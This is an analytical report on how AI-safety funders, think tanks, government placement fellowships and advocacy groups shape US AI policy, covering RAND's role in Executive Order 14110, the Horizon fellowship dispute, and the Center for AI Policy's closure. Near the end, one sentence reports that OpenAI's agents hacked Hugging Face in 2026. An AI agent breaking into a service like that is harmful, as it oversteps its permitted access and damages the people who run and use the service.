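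A private briefing reaches officials faster than a report and usually leaves no public record. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes an exception. On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed plan for Congress to require licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted privacy because the plan was unfinished.

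Circulating a draft privately lets staffers point out problems before the author has committed himself, and he can drop a bad idea without embarrassment. But people who would oppose the plan get no chance to answer it. RAND reviews its publications for quality and discloses who funded them. A document that is "not a RAND report" can circulate without either safeguard and still benefit from its author's position at RAND.

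Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million gift came in the same month as the email, and Politico mentioned the two together. The gift probably did not pay for the plan, since Alstott had already taken the plan to some 40 staffers by April 19. More likely, Open Philanthropy backed people who were already doing this kind of work.

Matheny then recommended licensing in testimony to the House Science Committee in June 2023. The panel also included CSET executive director Dewey Murdick, a venture capitalist, the head of the AI company Hugging Face and a Harvard fellow (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). In September Alstott and Murdick testified together before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Mitt Romney said that what he heard from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened. Two witnesses from different think tanks can look independent to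 a senator who does not know that they share a major donor.

By October, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included licensing in a framework for AI legislation. This matched Alstott's plan, but it is weak evidence that he influenced them, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to license AI companies, and Scharre at CNAS had advocated licensing too. Comparing Alstott's draft with the senators' early drafts might show whether they borrowed from it.

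Critics also suspected that licensing would protect the companies close to Open Philanthropy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench them. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Raji's worry about the effects of licensing is reasonable, whatever its supporters intended. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners". That makes it harder to argue that think tanks were promoting licensing for Anthropic's sake.

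Think tanks continue to propose specific changes to government rules. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists described a fellow's project to strengthen Executive Order 14409, an order on advanced AI. The fellow proposes independent assessment of AI models and published criteria for choosing the government's "trusted partners".

### RAND and Executive Order 14110

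On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Section 4 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards. It also required companies working on certain powerful models to report to the government on their training, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. Weights are the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model.

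In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz later repeated the main claims in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). By this account, a senior information scientist at RAND and some of his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

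RAND described a smaller role. Its spokesperson told Politico that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. After Biden left office, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true even if his staff wrote parts of it. Nevo told VentureBeat that he and the RAND centre he then ran had not known about the order, though their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it that did not concern security. He also said that the provisions on protecting model weights had already appeared in voluntary commitments the White House announced months before his team's report. If so, the White House cannot have got the idea from that report, but his point does not cover the rest of Section 4 or his colleagues' drafts.

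On December 14, 2023, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office announced the letter in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (2023). VentureBeat reported that Congress was concerned about a possible research partnership between NIST and RAND.

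Cruz's letter of September 13, 2024, was much more hostile. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, called the order part of a plan to control speech. He gave RAND two weeks to answer five requests, which Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) summarises. Among other things, he asked RAND to explain its role in detail, name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it, and list its federal grants and contracts related to AI or misinformation.

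The letter contains useful questions but little new evidence about who drafted the order, for which Cruz mostly cited Politico. He also argued that the order matched all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony, a claim that a later section examines. Some of his other claims were wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but VentureBeat had reported that Matheny left it at the end of 2023.

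| Claim | Basis | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 under its AI programme | The funder's records of the April and October gifts | Documented |
| RAND made recommendations for the order | RAND's spokesperson | RAND and its critics agree |
| RAND staff wrote substantial drafts, especially for Section 4 | Politico's reporting | Credible, but RAND describes a smaller role |
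| The order would have been different without RAND | Critics' inference | Unproven without the White House's earlier drafts |
| The gifts determined what RAND proposed | Critics' inference | RAND denies it, and Cruz cited no document that shows it |

In April 2024 two RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A think tank that helps write an executive order can see its ideas take effect without a vote in Congress, but the next president can remove them just as easily.

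### What independence policies can promise

All three think tanks told Politico that their donors do not decide their conclusions. Hiday said RAND has "strict guidelines" that stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and RAND also promises to screen projects for conflicts of interest. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said the centre keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Alexa Whaley of CNAS said the think tank takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources if the purpose fits its mission. The CNAS policy lets each researcher take sides, as Scharre did on licensing, so it does not ensure that the think tank's experts are balanced as a group.

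If the think tanks follow these policies, researchers have some protection when their findings annoy a donor, but donors still choose whom to fund. Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner noted in its article on Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan, a CSET scholar who joined him at the White House.

A funder has little need to tell a think tank's director what to think if it chose him because he already shared its views. Open Philanthropy gave reasons of this kind for its 2019 grant to CSET. Its staff considered CSET's director, Matheny, "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and believed that he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. They also thought that CSET shared their caution about regulating AI too soon.

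In 2019 Open Philanthropy seemed wary of regulating AI heavily too soon, yet in 2023 Matheny urged Congress to license it. This makes it unlikely that the funder picked him in order to get licensing, but it does not prove that he was independent, because AI had advanced a great deal in between and Open Philanthropy may well have changed its mind too. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, and Baker pointed out that some CSET researchers emphasised harms from existing AI.

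Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that the network was "all kind of hidden". Open Philanthropy published its main gifts to all three think tanks, often with its reasons. But a senator who hears a RAND witness won't learn about these gifts unless someone tells her or her staff look them up.

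### Other sources of money

Other foundations have funded AI work at these think tanks. The Hewlett Foundation granted $3 million over three years, starting in 2022, for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*). That is about 3% of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET between 2019 and 2021. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave CNAS a grant in 2024 for research on competition with China in AI and quantum technology, and for unofficial talks with China and Russia about military AI (*Center for a New American Security*). Grants like these support work that a funder focused on catastrophe might neglect.

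Some other donors share Coefficient Giving's concerns. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to help the government detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn gave about $1 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Such gifts make a think tank less dependent on a single funder, but they do little to broaden the questions it studies.

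When a government agency contracts for research, it wants the answer. Cruz's letter lists two such contracts, under which the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND in 2021 and 2022 for research related to misinformation. But an agency may be reluctant to pay for a study that could show its own policy to be mistaken, and it can lose interest when the government changes. InfluenceWatch reports that in 2026 the Defense Department announced it would limit its institutional ties with several think tanks, including CNAS.

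Industry money creates a more direct conflict of interest. A company that pays for a study of AI licensing may gain or lose sales if Congress follows the advice. Open Philanthropy sold nothing that a licensing law would affect, though Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and promised to give any returns to his philanthropy. Firms that rely on fees have interests too. Mark Beall, co-founder of Gladstone AI, stressed to VentureBeat that his company had accepted no philanthropic or venture capital money. But Gladstone sells AI testing to government and industry, and would presumably find more customers if the law required tests.

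Corporate gifts are also harder to trace, because companies, unlike private foundations, do not have to publish a list of their grants. A gift may stay private unless the company or the think tank discloses it.

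## Outside experts placed in government

Think tanks can lend staff to government as well as brief officials. In a placement, an outside expert works in a government office for a year or two, and a nonprofit, university or other outside body often pays some or all of the salary. The office gets help with a subject few of its own staff know well, but it comes to rely on work that others fund.

### How a placement works

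The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the AI placement programme that has caused the most argument. Applicants need no policy experience. According to a call for applicants posted by Rutgers University, fellows take ten weeks of part-time remote training and get help finding a host, which can be a congressional office, an executive agency or a think tank. Horizon then pays them between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience, for one or two years of full-time work. The host supervises them and decides what they work on.

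Most fellows stay in the field. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces a Horizon call for applications, reports that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports 100%, presumably at an earlier date. But people who apply to such a programme usually want a policy career already, so neither figure shows how many would have found these jobs without Horizon.

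In 2026 Horizon also began recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship. According to a notice on Opportunity Desk, the fellowship sends people with relevant experience to executive offices that work on AI security, and they start as soon as possible.

TechCongress is older than Horizon and works only with Congress. Travis Moore founded it after six years as a House staffer, during which he found he lacked the expertise to handle technology questions. It has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices for a year each, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and two-thirds of them went on to public service or nonprofits. Horizon is probably smaller, with about 85 colleagues and alumni in 2025. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a programme since 1973 that places scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies to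 work on a much broader range of subjects.

### Staff on loan to federal agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows executive agencies to borrow experts from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* if one of its principal functions is to offer services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency decides whether a nonprofit qualifies, and other agencies may then rely on its decision.

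The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets out the terms in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The expert must have held a career job at the home organisation for at least 90 days. That organisation and the agency sign an agreement covering the expert's duties, pay and supervision. A loan can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, though OPM advises that whoever benefits more should usually pay more.

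Borrowed experts can lead a project and assign work to federal employees but may not rate or discipline them. This limit used to be less clear. GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that written guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) allowed borrowed staff to supervise federal employees but did not explain where their authority stopped.

OPM also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent appointments, because the Act is not meant to help people change careers. Horizon advertises its fellowship as the start of a career in government, so any fellows who enter an agency under the Act do not quite fit its purpose, even if they later get a permanent job through normal hiring.

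Federal conflict-of-interest laws bar people on loan to the government from taking part in a matter in which they, their immediate family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. Policy views do not count as a financial interest, so a nonprofit that wants strict AI laws but owns no shares in AI companies could lend someone to work on those laws. OPM's summary does not mention a nonprofit's donors.

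Agencies keep their agreements for borrowed staff and need not send them to OPM, so outsiders have no central list. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked four agencies for their records. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he noted that agencies had finished the first 180 days of tasks under President Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. He asked for each person's title, office, duties and agreement.

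The letter also shows that such loans are ordinary, since the foundation was seeking money to help support 1,630 of them. In a press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, Cruz said large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government. But his examples of people paying officials' salaries were two rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and he named no company that was doing so.

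### Fellows in Congress

The same Act lists congressional agencies such as the Library of Congress among the bodies that may borrow staff, and lets OPM add "similar agencies", but it does not list the offices of members or committees. Press accounts often say, however, that the Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, as *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) does.

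The House has its own rules for fellows, which its Ethics Committee explains in the *House Ethics Manual* (2022). Since 1977, the House has banned private support for official work, and the committee counts free labour as support. Fellowships are an exception if they mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. An outside body must run the programme. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for them.

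An office should not give a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor or the fellow's employer. The manual gives the example of a drug company scientist who stays on the company's payroll while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her help as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

This rule is harder to apply to a nonprofit that wants a law passed but would make no money from it. If the law's passage counts as a benefit to the nonprofit, a fellow whose sponsor campaigns for AI safety could hardly work on an AI safety bill, whereas nearly every such fellow could if only financial benefits count. The manual does not specify which reading is right, so the answer depends largely on the office.

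| | Loan to an agency under the Act | House fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Exception in House ethics rules |
| Who pays | The agency, the home organisation or both | Usually the sponsor or the fellow's employer |
| Length | Two years, with up to two more | "Temporary", with no number of years in the manual |
| Conflict rule | No part in matters that affect the home organisation's finances | No duties that benefit the sponsor or employer |
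| Paperwork | A signed agreement on duties and pay | The sponsor's written confirmation, if the office asks |

Fellows the House does not pay are not its employees, and the committee acknowledges it technically cannot enforce House rules against them. It recommends that offices have fellows promise good conduct. The committee can still act against the member, who may be responsible for what a fellow does in the member's name. These rules do not cover senators' offices, where the best-known Horizon fellows worked.

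### The dispute over Horizon

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had their own organisation.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had one of the fellows. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI companies. Others worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and at three departments, including Defense.

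Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. His rule would keep most Horizon fellows off AI bills. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked instead for full disclosure of who paid the fellows, which would let them keep working on those bills. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation through which AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, paid for foreign policy experts in Congress.

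Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risks or direct them to particular congressional offices. But Open Philanthropy said in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also promised to value ideological diversity and expect no particular worldview. Applicants for the first group could reasonably have concluded that an interest in these risks would help. The document is weaker evidence about later groups, because Horizon's own page on the programme did not repeat the language.

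Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson both pointed out that TechCongress and the AAAS also pay for congressional fellows. This shows outside pay is normal in Congress, but Stretton objected to pay from a funder with its own policy goals.

Heinrich's office said that his fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator made the policy decisions. Young's office said that his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that supports chipmaking and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond.

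Horizon now places fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, written after August 2025, counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, as well as the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also taken fellows. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about chip export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

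The institute's funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to it from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage donor-advised funds. Donors recommend grants from these accounts, usually without being named in public filings. The public therefore can't tell who gave nearly half of the recorded money, and the couple's share could be higher.

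### Benjamin Buchanan and the chip controls

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner described federal records showing how Benjamin Buchanan moved from CSET, which Open Philanthropy largely funded, to the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's former director, already worked there and brought in Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, to help with AI policy under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly.

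The reimbursement greatly weakens the claim that a donor was paying a White House adviser, because taxpayers covered the cost. Critics can still object that Matheny recruited a former subordinate from a think tank with one dominant donor, and that people on loan normally keep the right to return to their old jobs. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also said that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

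The newspaper linked Buchanan's work to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, because Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep export controls on chips. It then reported that the administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which could mislead readers because there was more than one such rule. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened those limits a year later. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have also limited exports to much of the rest of the world. The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion rule in May 2025 but did not repeal the 2022 controls.

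Buchanan seems to have influenced chip policy, but he did so as a White House official. Semafor, as quoted by the *Examiner*, called him "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict exports. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first controls, so it shows that the company agreed with the policy but is little help in explaining why officials adopted it.

### From a fellow's desk to a bill

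A fellow's effect on policy is hard to infer. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

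The fellow could have helped. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Fellows from another programme, TechCongress, have worked on legislative text too. Lars Erik Schonander told Roll Call that he helped develop proposals for renewing a multibillion-dollar research programme for small businesses. Victoria Houed worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report, and she came away thinking that rank and committee seats matter more in Congress than good ideas.

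But Banks had other reasons to want the bill. National security hawks favour chip controls whether or not they worry about AI catastrophe. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because an office that plans to work on chips has good reason to ask for a fellow who understands them. Events can also create pressure for controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter controls after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

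Dated drafts of the GAIN AI Act would be the most useful evidence of whether the fellow influenced it. If the early versions did not put American buyers first, and the clause appeared after the fellow proposed it in a memo, the fellow probably influenced the text. If Banks's legislative director had written the clause before the fellow arrived, the suspicion would be much weaker. A fellow can also change a bill without acting for anyone else, so calendars and emails would be needed to show whether the fellow discussed it with Horizon or its donors. Recusal forms, in which staff agree to stay out of certain matters, would show whether the office had considered conflicts of interest and what it had kept the fellow away from.

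Later careers are weaker evidence. A permanent job means that the office valued the fellow, and it gives the fellow more time to influence policy, but it can't show who wrote a particular clause. Researchers could learn more by comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. If both groups introduced similar AI bills, the fellows probably made little difference to the agenda, though they may have improved the drafting.

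Few of these records are public. The *Examiner* got the records of Buchanan's loan through the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to Congress, so reporters have no similar way to demand drafts or calendars from Banks. A senator can also decline to answer.

### The shortage of technical staff

Supporters and critics of the fellowships largely agree that Congress has too few people who understand AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that staff come to him with no direction except that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Companies fill some of the gap with briefings that suit their own interests. Last year Meta also spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them.

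This is a good argument for accepting fellows. An office that turns one down may get its technical advice from Nvidia, which sells the chips in question. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

But the shortage also makes a fellow more likely to have influence. If nobody else in a senator's office understands how developers test AI models, the senior aide supervising the fellow will have trouble spotting a one-sided summary. Heinrich gave assurance that senior aides supervised his fellow, but that is less reassuring if none of them knew the subject as well as the fellow did.

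Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports from 1972 until the 1990s under a politically balanced board of legislators. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it, and Zach Graves of FAI thinks an equivalent today would need closer to $100 million. By comparison, Horizon's recorded grants averaged about $10 million a year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, considers privately funded fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on them when it could hire the experts itself.

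Congress can also train its existing staff, who stay on its payroll and answer only to it. FAI runs a training fellowship for conservative staff in Congress and the administration. But FAI is an outside group with views on AI policy, and it has also hosted Horizon fellows.

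## Advocacy groups: lobbying and public pressure

Advocacy groups work for a cause and openly ask officials to pass particular laws, whereas a fellow in a senator's office is supposed to work for the senator. The American groups that campaign on catastrophic AI risk are mostly small and only a few years old. Several lobby legislators and help draft bills, PauseAI US organises protests, and The Midas Project investigates AI companies.

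### Who does what

The table shows the main groups as they stood in late 2025. A 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors, so outsiders get much of their information about the groups' funding from grant lists that some funders publish.

| Group | Main work | What it wants | Funding and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobbying Congress, with its own research team | Action on present harms and on catastrophic risks, such as AI-aided biological weapons | Large Open Philanthropy grants to both its 501(c)(4) and its charity |
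| CAIS Action Fund | Lobbying Congress | Chip security, including ways to verify where advanced chips are | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| AI Policy Network | Lobbying Congress since early 2024 | Attention to the national security risks of AGI and of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people | Reportedly enough money for most of 2026 |
| Encode | Lobbying in Washington and the states | Safeguards against a wide range of risks | A fairly large Future of Life Institute grant; a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
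| Secure AI Project | Drafting and promoting state bills | AI safety laws in states such as California and New York | Seeking donors for 2026 and 2027 |
| PauseAI US | Protests, lobbying and more than 15 local groups | A treaty banning AGI and superintelligence until people can control them | The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported PauseAI |
| The Midas Project | Investigating AI companies | Transparency, privacy and ethical standards at those companies | One employee |

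The lobbying groups differ in how directly they talk about catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to answer any AI question a Washington office might ask, and has the largest team. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, concentrates on chips, which interest many legislators who would dismiss talk of extinction. The AI Policy Network is blunter. Gladstone AI co-founder Mark Beall, who leads its lobbying, has discussed loss of control of AI on Fox News.

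Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project alone, as Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. He produced The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on how OpenAI changed as it grew. One person can do this kind of work partly because it needs no access to legislators.

### How a lobbying campaign works

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, left an unusually full record of its work. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described that work in a fundraising appeal shortly before the group closed. He had good reason to present it favourably, but his account shows how lobbyists for a small group spend their time.

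CAIP campaigned for a complete model bill it had written, the Responsible AI Act. Under the bill, private auditors would check the most advanced AI systems, and a small government office could block a system if it found the audit inadequate. CAIP published the first edition in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to appeal to Republicans, relying more on auditors and less on bureaucracy. It also kept a list of smaller requests, such as protection for whistleblowers, for congressional offices that would never support the whole bill.

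Only a legislator can introduce a bill, so a group has to find a sponsor or improve a bill that already has one. CAIP often did the latter, endorsing about a dozen bills and suggesting edits to others. It also submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. Congress has to pass these bills, so a measure that would fail on its own can become law as part of one.

The next step is to build a coalition. According to Green-Lowe, one of the most common questions from congressional offices was what some other group thought of CAIP's policy, because offices didn't want to spend effort on a bill that others would block. CAIP talked to industry, open-source developers and copyright holders partly so that it could answer this question. It also recruited students from 25 colleges. In February 2025, 14 university teams demonstrated AI risks to congressional staff, and Representative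 Bill Foster spent half an hour at the event.

Advocacy groups spend much of their time in meetings. CAIP's staff held 406 meetings in under two years, roughly four a week. They aimed to spend half an hour each quarter with most of the aides responsible for AI, and used panels and happy hours to meet others. Green-Lowe estimated that the average aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single meeting could double that.

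Polls can help persuade policymakers that a measure is popular. In a British survey cited in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. But people can favour regulation without caring enough to vote on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A lobbying group that exists because of existential risk may therefore do better by talking about jobs or children, though it then risks getting a law that addresses those issues instead.

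A committee may also invite a group to testify. Beall has testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

CAIP's best evidence of influence is Green-Lowe's claim that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington norms, and none of the bills passed. He also noted that Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed, later wrote to AI companies in language that echoed CAIP's candidate survey. This suggests CAIP may have influenced him, but Kean had already pledged to promote AI safety and might have written anyway.

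### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

In spring 2025 Green-Lowe warned that CAIP would close within 30 days unless it found money, and it closed that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it several times, but the other large funders had not.

CAIP's supporters blame a bias towards research. Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and a former colleague thought five to one was more realistic. The colleague was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy, and someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%. That share of the $566 million that Manifund counted for 2025 would be about $14 million, roughly half of what Meta spent on lobbying that year.

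They also think the bias sustains itself. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, and none trained advocates. Major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. A research group can show its funder a finished report, while a lobbyist may have only a friendly relationship with a committee lawyer that could matter in three years.

Some of the limits on funding for lobbying have nothing to do with funders' opinions of it. Tax rules make it awkward for private foundations to give grants to 501(c)(4) groups, and Founders Pledge does not fund such groups at all. Some funders are also cautious because a clumsy campaign can make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals, and a staffer who has just met one group may not make time for a better one. CAIP's supporters answered that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and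 pointed out that Foster had attended more AI safety events after CAIP's.

CAIP also made mistakes. It began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and much of that team left soon after the first professionals arrived. Green-Lowe had to write legislation, manage the staff and, until October 2024, write every funding application. The group hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed about its direction. Several people familiar with the funders told the former colleague that these problems mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy, and the colleague came to give the problems more weight. Nobody the colleague consulted called CAIP harmful, but few people would call it that to someone who had just lost a job there.

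A third explanation, popular in online comments, is that funders with ties to AI companies did not want to fund advocacy for laws that would slow those companies down. The former colleague thought it more likely that some funders trusted the companies more than CAIP did. Green-Lowe could not say why donors had refused, despite several conversations with them.

Open Philanthropy's grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation suggest that it was willing to pay for lobbying, but it chose a group with experienced policy staff and a broad agenda. That left no well-funded group pressing Congress for a strong law and openly giving the risk of catastrophe as the reason. The former colleague knew of no other advocacy group that was still developing such a law. CAIP's own weaknesses probably explain why funders let it close, but they don't explain why no better-run group was doing the same job. The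 bias towards research seems a more plausible cause of that. The evidence of bias would be much stronger if funders now turned down a well-managed successor with the same demands.

### Pressure from outside

PauseAI, an international network of campaigners, thinks better arguments alone will not get politicians to act. At its conference in the European Parliament, a member of the Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with its case but could not act without public support. The network had spent about $600,000 since 2023 trying to build that support. PauseAI US also lobbies, and reports more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers.

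*Go mobilize* compares AI protests with earlier ones against genetically modified crops and offers AI protesters some encouragement. It found that small protests against both received far more coverage than their size would suggest, and that sudden "trigger events" helped turn European opinion against the crops. It named the lack of political allies as the main obstacle for AI protesters.

In 2026, volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The timing suggests that news brought in more people than organising did. The demand for a pause also now has a sponsor in Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, whose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop the most advanced AI development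 until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Two petitions on the site Resistbot, *No More Blank Checks for AI* and *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, support the bill.

Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement, fears that it would expose "reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Violence makes this worry more serious. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI bars its members from any illegal activity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a violent attack that AI safety groups also condemned, but draws nearly the opposite lesson from Leicht's. It suggests that experts had frightened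 people before building a broad movement that could turn their anger into politics.

Pull The Plug, a British group of about 300 people, goes further than PauseAI by disrupting industry events. Its organisers say that an anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds the group.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank". It may make moderate groups look sensible by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable. It is hard to tell which effect it has had, because groups often turn to radical methods in response to how the moderates are doing.

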